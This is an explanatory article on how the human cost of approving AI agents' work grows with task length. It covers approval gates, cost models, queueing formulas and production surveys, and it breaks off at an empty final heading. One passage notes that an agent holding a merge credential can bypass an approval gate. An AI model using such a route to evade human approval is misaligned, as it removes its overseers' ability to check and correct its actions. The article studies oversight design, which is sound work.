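# How the cost of human approval grows with the length of an AI agent's task

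## Approval gates and the costs they add

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by reading files, running commands and using the results to choose what to do next. An approval gate is a point where the agent stops and can continue only if a person approves. Developers add gates because agents make mistakes, and some, such as deleting a database or paying the wrong account, are hard to reverse. But gates take time, because someone has to notice the request, work out what the agent has been doing, examine the work and answer, and the agent often does nothing while it waits. This hardly matters on a task of a few minutes, but agents now work for much longer. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a coding run of 25 hours. So it matters whether the cost of approval grows in proportion to the length of the task, or faster, or slower.

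### A task of 400 steps

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move an online shop from one payment provider to another. The agent works in a loop, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) breaks down into perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. The software around the model (the "harness") supplies the current state of the work, the model chooses an action, and a tool carries it out. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a file editor or a command line. The result then becomes part of the model's context, the text the model works from on the next pass.

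An agent step is one pass through the loop, usually one model call and the tool use that follows. Sources count steps differently. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026), a proposed cost model for software projects that agents carry out, counts every model call as an action, including calls in which the model only plans or checks its own work.

Suppose the payment job takes 400 steps. The agent reads the code and writes a plan in the first 40, edits files and runs tests in the next 300, and repairs what broke and submits the change in the last 60. These numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines a day of traces from a deployed coding agent and shows one session that reached step 261. At that step, the model processed 166,721 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context to write 151 new ones.

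If the developer wants to approve or reject work before step 400, the harness has to stop the agent at a gate along the way. The work between two gates is a segment, and the number of steps in it is the spacing, *k*. A gate after every 50 steps divides the payment job into eight segments, and the last one ends with the finished change.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the system saves the pending action with all its parameters, sends a request to whoever may approve it, and suspends the work that depends on it. If the approver agrees, the work resumes from where it stopped. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the refusal and the reasons for it. Many systems also save their state for other purposes, such as restarting after a crash, but these saves are not approval gates when no person is involved.

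### What the person approves

The narrowest gate covers a single command. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, stops for approval in Manual mode before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. If 120 of the 400 steps in the payment job run commands that need approval, the developer faces 120 gates from commands alone.

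A file edit gives the person slightly more to review, usually a diff, which lists the lines that the edit removes and adds. The 130 edits in the payment job add 130 gates.

A plan gate comes before the agent makes any changes. Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the user accepts. The payment job would have one such gate, around step 40. The developer approves only the plan, and the agent may still carry it out badly.

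At a milestone gate, for instance once refunds work with the new provider, the person reviews everything done since the previous gate. The last option is to review only the finished result, typically as a pull request, which is a request to merge a change into the shared code. *Guarded Commits* (2026) uses a merge by an agent as its running example, because restoring the agent's own files does not cleanly undo a merge. According to the paper, the credential for merging must belong to a component that checks for approval, because an agent that holds the credential can merge directly and bypass the gate.

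El-Ramly divides this range into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, a person approves every agent action. The levels below it require one review per task, then one per user story (a description of one thing a user wants to do), then one per feature or group of stories. If the payment job counts as a single feature, it needs 400 reviews at the highest level and one at the lowest.

Real systems mix these kinds of gates. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific workflow platform whose agents can read logs and edit the user's own workflow files without asking. They always need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, since such a write could change the agent's own permissions. They also need approval for every workflow submission, even after the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a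 rule by which the agent asks a person when its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a set budget. Under rules like these, the number of gates depends on a task's contents as well as its length.

### Gates that block and reviews that do not

Unlike in the cases so far, an agent can keep working while it waits for approval. In *Agent-First Tool API*, only the gated action waits. The agent gets a reference number for the pending request, can do other work, and receives the decision later. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system in which several agents can have requests pending at once, with each agent paused at its own action while the others continue.

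In Claude Code's acceptEdits mode, the agent can edit files inside the working directory without a prompt, and the user reviews the edits afterwards. This review is not an approval gate, because the agent continues without waiting for an answer.

Review of this kind removes most of the waiting, but the person still has to inspect the work, and an error can affect more steps before anyone catches it. If the agent misreads the refund rules at step 90 and the developer notices at step 200, the 110 steps in between may all be wrong. Continuing during review also helps only if the agent has work that doesn't depend on the approval, and it probably has very little while the payment plan awaits approval.

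### The costs of one gate

The table shows what happens at one blocking gate in the payment job, starting when the agent stops. The last column distinguishes between effects on the reviewer's hours, the project's schedule and the computing bill.

| Cost | What happens | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | The request sits until a reviewer starts on it | Calendar; some computing, since the agent's machine stays reserved |
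| Resumption lag | The reviewer comes from other work and needs time before making a first useful move | Reviewer, calendar |
| Inspection time | The reviewer examines the segment: reads the diff, tries the checkout page | Reviewer, calendar |
| Decision | The reviewer approves, rejects or asks for changes | Reviewer, calendar |
| Restart | The harness restores the agent's state and the model takes up its context again | Computing, calendar |
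| Rework, after a rejection | The agent discards work and does it again; the reviewer explains the fault and checks the new version | All three |

Calendar time, computing time and people's working time should be counted separately, because none of them can be worked out from the others. A developer who answers two hours late adds two hours to the calendar time but nothing to her own working time. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports the totals for one long project in which an agent designed and tested neural networks. The project took about ten weeks, roughly 90% of which went on queues and model training, and used around 2,400 hours of GPU time. People spent one to two hours a day on passive oversight during active phases, in addition to their recorded interventions.

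In Chang and colleagues' production traces of 35,037 coding sessions, the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime executing. Most idle gaps lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. These gaps include waits for approval, for the user's next instruction and for other agents, and the share due to approval is unknown.

Those gaps also raise the computing bill. The service keeps a model's processed context in a cache, which in this deployment expired after five minutes. If the answer comes later, the model must process the whole context again. This happened at least once in 59.4% of the sessions, and Chang and colleagues estimate that it accounted for 31.5% of the total monetary cost. At the prices they used, a context of 166,721 tokens costs about 8 cents to read from the cache and about $1.04 to process again, so a reviewer who takes six minutes instead of four can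 make the restart some twelve times as expensive.

Existing cost models are coarsest in how they account for the reviewer's own time. El-Ramly multiplies the number of checkpoints by the average duration of a review and by the reviewer's hourly cost. That average combines resumption lag, inspection and decision, and the model has no term for waiting. Opening the request, recalling the task and recording an answer take the same time however much work is under review, and the cost of that time is the fixed review cost. Inspection time depends on how much there is to inspect, so an average duration from reviews of 50 steps may be a poor guide to reviews of 200.

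In El-Ramly's model, each rejection takes tokens for the agent's new attempt and a person's time to find the fault and direct the repair. Rework multiplies the token bill by 1 + *rn*, where *r* is the share of outputs that reviewers or automatic checks reject and *n* is the average number of extra attempts per rejection. With 30% rejected and 1.5 extra attempts, the factor is 1.45. El-Ramly regards this as a lower bound because the input for a second attempt must also include the rejected work and the reviewer's comments. He has not yet tested the model on project data.

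Measurements with AI critics, not human reviewers, suggest that sending an agent back to revise its work costs more than checking it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares four critics with four successive rounds of criticism on a set of command-line tasks. Checking cost about 14 cents per attempt either way. The agent's own work, including revisions, cost 48 cents with four critics and 63 cents with four rounds, and accuracy was nearly the same (65.8% and 66.1%). The successive rounds probably cost more because each one restarts the agent, whereas several critics can pool their objections before it revises anything. A human reviewer adds wages and delay to every round.

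### Three kinds of growth

The cost of approval grows linearly if it doubles when the task doubles in length, superlinearly if it more than doubles, and sublinearly if it less than doubles. Suppose approvals on the 400-step payment job take two hours of the developer's time. On an 800-step job of the same kind, four hours would be linear growth, six hours superlinear and three hours sublinear.

If cost is proportional to length to the power *b*, called the growth exponent, doubling the length multiplies the cost by 2<sup>*b*</sup>. Doubling the length therefore doubles the cost when *b* is 1 (linear growth), multiplies it by about 2.8 when *b* is 1.5, and multiplies it by about 1.4 when *b* is 0.5.

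The number of gates, the reviewer's hours and the elapsed time can grow at different rates. With a gate every 50 steps, the 800-step job has sixteen gates instead of eight, but the reviewer's hours double only if the later gates take as long as the earlier ones. Even then, the elapsed time may grow by a larger or smaller factor, depending on how quickly somebody picks up each request.

### What production systems ask people to approve

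In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Of the 21 production systems, 15 could pause an agent and ask a person for approval. The only more common control, found in 16 systems, was an advance limit on which tools, files and networks an agent could reach. Fourteen systems had written policies.

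Most of these systems asked for approval of one command or call at a time. Claude Code asked before each shell command, the general-purpose agent Manus before each terminal command, and ChatGPT's Actions feature before each call to an outside service. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts. Fewer systems asked about anything larger. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, asked for approval of its plan and later of its pull request.

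Approval requests varied widely in how much information they showed. ChatGPT Actions and Manus by default showed the least, little more than a request to allow the action. Claude Code showed the raw text of the command, which most people who aren't programmers cannot judge. Google's Gemini CLI added an explanation of the risk when it asked for wider permissions. Claude Code's file edits and Devin's pull requests included full diffs, and GitHub Copilot's agent mode showed a summary that the user could expand for detail.

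Wang and colleagues point out that the rarer gates, those for edits and plans, showed reviewers the most information, while the single-command prompts that dominate daily use showed the least. A one-line command takes seconds to read, but it doesn't show the agent's reason for running it or what the agent did beforehand. A careful reviewer has to find that information elsewhere, but others can answer without it, so a short inspection time may just mean that the reviewer checked very little.

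The survey is limited to public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, and it counts which systems offer a mechanism, not how often people use it. Its description of the two best-known coding agents is also out of date. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start by default in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option, *Auto-review*, which sends the agent's requests to step outside its sandbox (the restricted environment in which it runs) to a separate reviewer agent. Neither check is an approval gate in the sense used here, since no person approves anything. Users can still write rules that force a prompt, and Anthropic advises against treating the automatic mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

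## When total cost grows in proportion to task length, faster or slower

A simple formula combines the fixed review cost with inspection time. Suppose a task has *n* agent steps with a gate after every *k* of them, each gate has a fixed review cost of *F* minutes, and each step takes *a* minutes to inspect. The task then has *n*/*k* gates, and the reviewer's total time in minutes is

*H* = (*n*/*k*) × *F* + *a* × *n*

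This form of the formula leaves out rejections and assumes that the reviewer reads each step exactly once. For the payment job, the illustrative values are *F* = 5 minutes and *a* = 0.25 minutes.

### A gate every 20 steps

With a gate every 20 steps, the 400-step job has 20 gates. Their fixed time totals 100 minutes and inspection takes another 100, so the developer spends 200 minutes. An 800-step job has 40 gates and takes 400 minutes of the developer's time. The total grows linearly because each step adds *F*/*k* + *a*, here half a minute, however many steps there are.

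Changing the spacing between gates changes the approval time per step, but the total still grows in proportion to task length. With a gate every 10 steps, approval takes 300 minutes for the shorter job and 600 for the longer one. With a gate every 50 steps, it takes 140 and 280. Approval takes at least a quarter of a minute per step at any spacing, because somebody still has to read the work.

The fixed cost may rise over a long job, because a developer returning at step 700 has more to recall than one returning at step 40. If it starts at 5 minutes and rises by only six seconds with each gate, the totals become 219 and 478 minutes, and the growth exponent between the two lengths is about 1.13.

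### Four gates, however long the job

Suppose the developer wants four gates in all, the last on the finished change. At 400 steps, fixed overhead takes 20 minutes and inspection takes 100, for a total of 120. At 800 steps, the overhead is still 20 minutes but inspection takes 200, for a total of 220. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the total by 1.83, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.87.

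All of the saving is in the fixed part of the cost. The cost of inspecting new work still grows in proportion to task length, and on a long enough task it far exceeds the rest. With the same four gates, the exponent is 0.64 between 100 and 200 steps but 0.99 between 6,400 and 12,800. The cost of a very long task can grow much more slowly than its length only if reviewers spend less time on each step, for instance by sampling the work or reading a summary of it.

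Rework after rejections offsets some of the saving. With a gate every 20 steps, segments stay the same length, so the expected rework per gate is constant and total expected rework grows in proportion to task length. With four gates, doubling the task length doubles each segment, here from 100 steps to 200. If the step error rate (the chance that a step introduces an error when everything before it was correct) is 0.5%, a 100-step segment has a 61% chance of being error-free, while a 200-step segment has only a 37% chance. Rejecting the longer segment can also discard twice as much work. The best spacing therefore depends on both the error rate and the reviewer's time.

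### Reading everything again at each gate

Inspection grows far faster if the developer goes back to the beginning each time. With a gate every 20 steps, she reads 20 steps at the first gate, 40 at the next, and all 400 at the last. Over *m* gates this adds up to *k* × *m*(*m* + 1)/2 steps. Since *m* is *n*/*k*, total inspection time is

*a* × (*n*<sup>2</sup>/2*k* + *n*/2)

and the squared term soon dominates. For the 400-step job the developer reads 4,200 steps, which takes 1,050 minutes. For the 800-step job she reads 16,400, which takes 4,100 minutes, or more than 68 hours. The last gate alone takes her 200 minutes.

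| Pattern of review | 400 steps | 800 steps | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate every 20 steps, new work only | 200 min | 400 min | 1.00 |
| Four gates, new work only | 120 min | 220 min | 0.87 |
| Gate every 20 steps, everything re-read | 1,150 min | 4,300 min | 1.90 |

The totals in the last row include the fixed cost of the gates, 100 and 200 minutes.

Re-reading produces this growth only if the number of gates rises with the length of the task. If both jobs have four gates and the developer re-reads everything at each one, inspection takes 250 minutes for the shorter job and 500 for the longer, which is linear. The amount re-read at each gate also has to keep growing. If the developer re-reads only the previous 40 steps, inspection takes 285 minutes for the shorter job and 585 for the longer, which is very close to linear.

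Skimming the earlier work at each gate is probably more realistic than re-reading all of it or none of it. Suppose the developer reads the new work in full at each gate and spends a tenth of the usual inspection time on everything before it. Her total time, including fixed overhead, is 295 minutes at 400 steps, 790 at 800 and 2,380 at 1,600. The growth exponent is 1.42 between 400 and 800 steps and 1.59 between 800 and 1,600, so an exponent measured on short tasks would understate the growth on long ones.

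The developer has good reason to recheck earlier work, because a change at step 300 can break refund code she approved at step 120, and she won't see that by reviewing only the new segment. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) gives a formal model that allows for this. Its total loss is the mismatch between the agent's output and what the person wanted, plus a cost *c*(*s*) for each stage *s* at which the person reviews. That cost is the effort of inspecting the partial deliverable and giving feedback. If the effort grows with the size of the deliverable and reviews come at regular intervals, the sum of the review costs grows roughly with the square of the task's length. If the person looks only at what is new, *c*(*s*) stays flat and the sum grows linearly. The model allows any set of review stages, including unevenly spaced ones.

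Elapsed time depends more on the number of gates than the reviewer's hours do. If every request waits 30 minutes for an answer, 20 gates add 10 hours and 40 gates add 20 hours. Four gates add two hours to either job. The constant wait is a simplification, since requests wait longer when reviewers are busy.

### How many gates longer tasks get

Short spacing between interventions seems to be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. If systems like these took on longer tasks with the same spacing, the number of interventions would grow linearly with task length. But some of them may stop within ten steps because their tasks are short, and the figure doesn't show what their designers would do with an 800-step task.

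Developers can also keep each task small. Those interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly delegated small tasks, rarely watched the agent at work and relied on reviewing the final output. Each task then has a single gate, but the total cost of a project grows in proportion to the number of tasks. A developer who splits a large project into 40 small tasks instead of 20 has twice as many reviews to do.

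Milestones raise a similar difficulty. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The total cost of milestone reviews grows in proportion to task length if longer tasks have proportionally more milestones, but more slowly if the milestones just get bigger. An 800-step payment job covering two shops would presumably have twice as many milestones as a job covering one, but a job that takes 800 steps because the code is badly organised might have no more than the one-shop job.

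### The ACEM cost model

El-Ramly's ACEM (August 2026) is the closest published counterpart to the formula above. For each task, it adds the cost of reviews to the expected human cost of rework. The review cost is the number of checkpoints times their average duration times the hourly cost. The rework cost is the rejection rate times the hours a person spends on each rejected output times the same hourly cost. The total for a project is the sum over its tasks.

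Review duration and rejection rate are constants for each type of task, so the human cost is linear in the number of checkpoints. How it grows with task length depends on the level of oversight. If a person approves every action, the cost is linear in the number of actions. With one review per task, it is linear in the number of tasks, and the number of actions within each task has no effect. With one review per feature, a feature that takes twice as many actions costs no more to review unless the person making the estimate enters a longer review duration.

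El-Ramly writes that when people review only at milestones, their cost "would not scale proportionally with task volume". This is right for the fixed part of a review but doubtful for inspection. In the payment job, a review of 20 steps takes 10 minutes. A manager who measured that review and planned four gates would budget 40 minutes whether the job was short or long. Reading all the work would actually take 120 minutes for the shorter job and 220 for the longer.

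The formula in the ACEM paper does not relate inspection time to the amount of work, so inspection time has to be entered by hand. In the paper's worked examples, El-Ramly allows 10 minutes to review a form field with validation, which the agent produces in four steps, and an hour to review a complex feature of about 25 actions. Both come to about two and a half minutes per action, which implies that inspection time is roughly proportional to the work. He chose both durations for illustration, so they are not evidence about real reviewers.

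Adding rework changes the comparison:

| | Form field | Complex feature |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | 4 | about 25 |
| Review | 10 min | 60 min |
| Chance of rejection | 15% | 45% |
| Human time per rejection | 20 min | 180 min |
| Expected human time in all | 13 min | 141 min |
| Human cost | $6.51 | $117.50 |
| Model cost | $0.38 | $35.48 |

The complex feature takes about six times as many actions but nearly eleven times as much human time, and rework accounts for most of the difference. Its hourly rate is also higher ($50 rather than $30), so the dollar cost rises even faster. The complex feature is harder as well as longer, so the examples cannot show the effect of length alone.

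ACEM is also uncalibrated, so an organisation has to estimate the constants from a pilot with at least three tasks for each combination of output type and complexity. El-Ramly advises repeating the pilot when the agent, the model or the domain changes. He assumes a constant rejection rate but acknowledges that it may fall during a project. For now, ACEM can forecast from assumptions about review, but it doesn't estimate the growth exponent.

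*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) instead treats reviewers' pay as fixed. The human cost is the number of developers times their salary over the length of the project, and supervision limits how much agent work they can handle. Another review adds no cost while the team has spare time. Once it has none, some of the agents sit underused and the team finishes less work in the same period. This is a reasonable way to account for salaried staff, whereas a charge per review suits a contractor paid by the hour. If review time grew faster than task length, a team at its limit would deliver later, and its wage bill would rise only because the project lasted longer.

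### Measured overhead with a model as the reviewer

In *StateGuard*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the cost of review varied with its frequency, using a small language model (Qwen3-8B) as the reviewer. The agent, which analyses data, stops at set points while the reviewer checks its recent work. It then continues, with a correction if the reviewer found a fault. These stops block the agent as an approval gate does, but no person takes part.

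The reviewer checked the work after every three agent steps on DABstep, a set of data-analysis questions, and after every five on DAComp-DE, in which the agent builds or modifies data pipelines. A step is one round of reasoning, action and result. On LongDS-Bench, where each task is a series of about 33 questions, the reviewer checked the work between questions. The last two columns below are approximate because they are products of the averages that Liao and colleagues report.

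| Benchmark | Reviews per task | Model calls per task | Seconds per call | Seconds per review | Review time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DABstep | 2.3 | 7.3 | 15.0 | 48 | 2 min |
| DAComp-DE, building | 12.0 | 30.6 | 31.5 | 80 | 16 min |
| DAComp-DE, modifying | 12.3 | 35.1 | 26.9 | 77 | 16 min |
| LongDS-Bench | 33.1 | 134.5 | 18.4 | 75 | 41 min |

Across the rows, review time per task varies about 23-fold, the number of reviews 14-fold, and the time per review only 1.7-fold. Liao and colleagues conclude that overhead depends mainly on how often reviews happen, and much less on how often the reviewer orders a repair. The reviewer ordered between 0.20 and 0.52 repairs per task.

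This fits the linear case but is weak evidence for it. Liao and colleagues estimate a task's overhead by multiplying the number of reviews by the average cost of one, so their method itself produces some of the proportionality. The rows also compare different kinds of work rather than the same work at different lengths. And an average per review would hide any tendency for later reviews in a task to take longer than earlier ones.

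StateGuard's design also avoids the quadratic case. At each review, the model receives the steps it has not yet dealt with and, at most, a compact index of earlier results. It retrieves an earlier result in full only when it needs to check a dependency. Software could present work to a human reviewer in the same way, but a person would still have to get back into the task at every gate, while a model that answers within half a minute has no comparable delay.

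The total cost can also grow more slowly than the number of reviews. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, an attempt cost an average of 47 cents with one round of AI criticism, 61 cents with two and 77 cents with four. Quadrupling the rounds raised the total by only 64%, because the agent's work before the first round costs the same however many rounds follow. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 65.6% with the second round and barely changed after that.

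### The missing measurement

No study found so far plots the total time people spend on review against the length of the agent's task. The closest evidence is a chart in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which shows the coding agents' success and the rate of human intervention by how long a person would have needed for the task. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes. The chart counts tasks with an intervention rather than the time people spent, and someone who redirects an agent is not necessarily answering a request for approval.

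According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% and 13% in March. As a rough test, if interventions and failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of task length, doubling the length would square the share of tasks that avoided both. October's 46% would then fall to about 21%, and March's 23% to about 5%. The actual shares for the longer tasks, 35% and 13%, were well above those predictions.

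So the share of tasks that need intervention seems to grow less than proportionally with length, at least between these two bands. Total human effort may grow differently, because researchers may hand over only the long tasks that suit an agent. A task with one intervention also counts the same as a task with ten, and a single intervention may take much longer on a seven-hour task than on a three-hour one.

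*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a comparison of how much human review two systems needed to reach the same reliability of 76%. One needed 39.2% review and the other 29.6%, although their accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. If those shares held on longer tasks, review would grow in proportion to task length for both systems, and the first would need about a third more of it. The shares might not hold, because an agent that makes more mistakes on longer tasks would probably need people to review a larger share of its work.

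Most studies that observe reviewers directly have been too short to show how approval cost grows with task length. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) observed developers supervising coding agents on tasks that fitted into 40 minutes, and leaves longer projects spread over several sessions to future work. Tasks that short can show how a person inspects a change, but not how long she needs to pick up the same job on its third day. Until a study follows reviewers through tasks of very different lengths, any growth exponent for approval cost has to come from separate estimates of the number of gates, the fixed cost of each, the inspection time per step and the rejection rate.

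## Waiting for a reviewer

The half-hour wait assumed above for every request was a placeholder. The actual wait depends mostly on how busy the reviewer is and whether she is at work. Waits can be long even when every review is short, because a request often arrives while she is answering another.

### How a queue builds up

Utilisation is the share of a reviewer's available time that reviews already take up. If eight requests arrive in an average hour and each takes six minutes, she is busy for 48 minutes of the hour, so her utilisation is 80%. The simplest queueing formula gives the average wait before she starts on a new request:

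mean wait = service time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

Service time is the average length of a review. If it is six minutes, the mean wait is 6 minutes at 50% utilisation, 24 minutes at 80% and 54 minutes at 90%. One more request an hour raises utilisation from 80% to 90% and more than doubles the wait, because the reviewer then has only six spare minutes an hour to clear a backlog.

The formula assumes a single reviewer who is always available and answers requests in order. It also assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Utilisation has to stay below 100%, because otherwise work arrives at least as fast as the reviewer can do it and the queue has no stable average length.

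A team that doubts these assumptions can estimate the wait from its own records. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review of AI output, uses Little's law. Under this law, the average wait equals the number of open requests divided by the rate at which reviewers clear them. If 20 requests are open and the reviewer clears ten an hour, a new one waits about two hours.

Requests wait less when reviewers share a queue. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models several experts who take cases from one queue, which stays stable as long as cases arrive more slowly than the experts together can handle them. If two reviewers share a queue and each is 80% busy, the mean wait falls from 24 minutes to about 11. But both reviewers must be able to judge any request, and a reviewer new to a task may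 take longer.

### More gates make every wait longer

Suppose that all the agents sharing a reviewer stop every 40 steps, which keeps her busy 20% of the time. Each request waits 1.5 minutes, so the 400-step payment job, with ten gates, waits 15 minutes in total. If all the agents instead stop every 10 steps and a review still takes six minutes, she is busy 80% of the time and each request waits 24 minutes. The payment job now has four times as many gates and waits 16 hours in total, 64 times as long as before.

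Shorter segments should be quicker to review, which reduces the effect. If each review takes five minutes plus a quarter of a minute per step, as before, it lasts 15 minutes at the wider spacing and 7.5 at the closer one. Utilisation then rises only from 20% to 40%, and the payment job's total wait goes from 38 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes.

Longer tasks can have the same effect as placing gates closer together. If a team starts as many tasks each week as before but they are twice as long, the reviewer gets twice as many requests. If each review takes six minutes and the reviewer's utilisation rises from 40% to 80%, the wait per gate rises from 4 minutes to 24. Each task also has twice as many gates, so its total wait grows twelvefold. If the team instead keeps the same number of agents running, utilisation stays the same and the total wait only doubles.

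### Blocked agents send no new requests

The 16-hour figure is too high for a small team, because the simple formula assumes that requests keep arriving no matter how many agents are waiting. An agent at a blocking gate can't send another request until it gets an answer. *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications* (Sztrik, 2001) describes this kind of queue, often called the machine-repair problem, in which a broken machine can't break down again while it waits for the repairer.

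Suppose four agents share the reviewer and each takes three minutes per step. With a gate every 10 steps, each agent works for 30 minutes between requests. The reviewer would be busy 80% of the time if the agents never had to stop for her, but because they do, she is busy only 60% of the time. The average wait is just under 4 minutes, assuming exponential working and review times, and the payment job's 40 waits add up to about 2.6 hours. With a gate every 40 steps, the total wait is 9 minutes, so closer gates still multiply it by about 17.

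A textbook chapter on computer performance, *Bounds on Performance*, gives limits that hold without the exponential assumption. If *N* agents work for *Z* minutes between requests and a review takes *S* minutes, the average time from request to answer is at most *N* × *S* and at least the larger of *S* and *N* × *S* − *Z*. For the four agents, the upper limit is 24 minutes, including 18 minutes of waiting. For 20 agents, the lower limit is 90 minutes, including 84 minutes of waiting.

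The two lower limits meet at 1 + *Z*/*S* agents, which Sztrik calls the saturation number. Here it is six. Well beyond that, each extra agent adds about six minutes to every agent's response time and almost nothing to the team's output. Blocking limits the queue only by leaving agents idle, and with 20 agents, each one works for at most 30 minutes out of every two hours.

The simple formula fits better when requests come from a large pool, such as the contributors to a public code repository. The wait then has no upper limit, even if the reviewer is mostly free, because many requests can arrive together. If eight agents start at the same time and finish their plans in the same minute, their requests wait 21 minutes on average, even if the reviewer has no other work.

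### A few long reviews delay all the others

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula drops the assumption about review times. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply it to people who check AI output. It multiplies the simple formula by a factor for how much review times vary:

mean wait = service time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × (1 + *c*<sup>2</sup>)/2

Here *c*<sup>2</sup> is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. If every review takes exactly 6 minutes, *c*<sup>2</sup> is 0 and the average wait at 80% utilisation is 12 minutes. With exponential review times, *c*<sup>2</sup> is 1 and the wait is 24 minutes, as before. If nine reviews in ten take 2 minutes and the tenth takes 42, the mean is still 6 minutes, but *c*<sup>2</sup> is 4 and the average wait is an hour, because a long review holds up everything that arrives during it.

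Answering short requests first would cut the average wait in this example from 60 minutes to 22, though long requests would wait 79 minutes instead of 60. The reviewer would have to know in advance which requests are short. It is easy to tell a single command from a milestone, but harder to tell when a small diff raises a difficult question.

AI assistance can make review times more uneven. In an illustration by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person checks the output for half an hour, and 15% of outputs later come back for repair, which brings the average to 51 minutes. If a new task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. Waits are shorter with AI only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the time saved then matters more than the variation.

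Rejected work also goes back into the queue. If a reviewer spends 60% of her time on first reviews and rejects 30% of everything she sees, including resubmissions, each segment needs 1.43 reviews on average and she is busy 86% of the time. If review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of six minutes, the average wait rises from 9 minutes to 36. She may respond by checking less, which shortens the queue but lets more errors through.

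### Nights and weekends

A reviewer who works eight hours a day is away two-thirds of the time. A request that arrives while she is away waits an average of eight hours for her to return, so the average wait for a request arriving at a random hour is 5.3 hours. If she works nine to five from Monday to Friday, the average rises to 15.2 hours, mainly because of the 64 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning.

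Multiplying these averages by the number of gates would overstate the delay, because a blocked agent makes only one request per night. The total depends on how many nights the run crosses. The table shows the payment job starting at 9 a.m. and taking three minutes per step. To isolate the effect of office hours, the calculation treats every day as a working day, with the reviewer free from nine to five and each review taking six minutes regardless of segment length.

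| Gates | Nights spent waiting, 400 steps | Total wait, 400 steps | Nights spent waiting, 800 steps | Total wait, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps | 2 | 31 hours | 5 | 78 hours |
| Four in all | 2 | 28 hours | 4 | 56 hours |
| Only at the end | 1 | 4 hours | 1 | 8 hours |

On a 400-step task, the agent waits only three hours longer with 40 gates than with four, because it stops for two nights in both cases. With a single gate at the end, the agent works through the night and waits only for the office to open.

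Doubling the length of the job with a gate every 10 steps multiplies the wait by 2.5, partly because of when the job happens to end. In the long run, the reviewer gets through about 14 gates a day, so every 14 gates add a night, and the wait grows linearly in jumps of nearly 16 hours. A small delay can cause one of these jumps, because an agent that asks at 5:05 p.m. instead of 4:55 waits until morning, or until Monday if it asks on a Friday.

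### Requests that nobody has noticed

An agent can also wait for a reviewer who is free but doesn't know she is needed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured this delay in a simulation where each of 12 participants supervised four military drones. Each participant did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

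Cummings and Mitchell divided the drones' delays into three parts. Interaction, from selecting a drone in difficulty to sending it a solution, took 81.5 seconds on average. Queueing, while the operator dealt with another drone, took 35.0 seconds. The longest delay, 263.7 seconds on average, came from lost situation awareness, when a drone needed attention but the operator was inactive and hadn't realised it. This accounted for 63% of all delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. For an approval gate, queueing and unnoticed time would both count as waiting, while interaction would cover the review itself, including the time to get back into the task.

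These delays reduce how many machines one person can supervise. The usual estimate divides the time a machine can work alone by the time each interaction takes, and adds one. By this estimate, one person can supervise six agents that each work for 30 minutes and then need a six-minute review. Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time to the interaction time. If each request also goes unnoticed for six minutes, the estimate falls to 3.5 agents. In their data, counting the waits lowered the estimate by 36% to 67%, depending on the software the operators used.

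The exact split probably doesn't carry over to coding agents. Only three people used each version of the software, and some problems, such as a drone left circling after the operator forgot to act, were easy to overlook, whereas an approval request normally comes with a notification. But a notification doesn't help much if the developer is in a meeting, and four of the five harnesses tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) wait indefinitely for an answer.

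### Measured approval times

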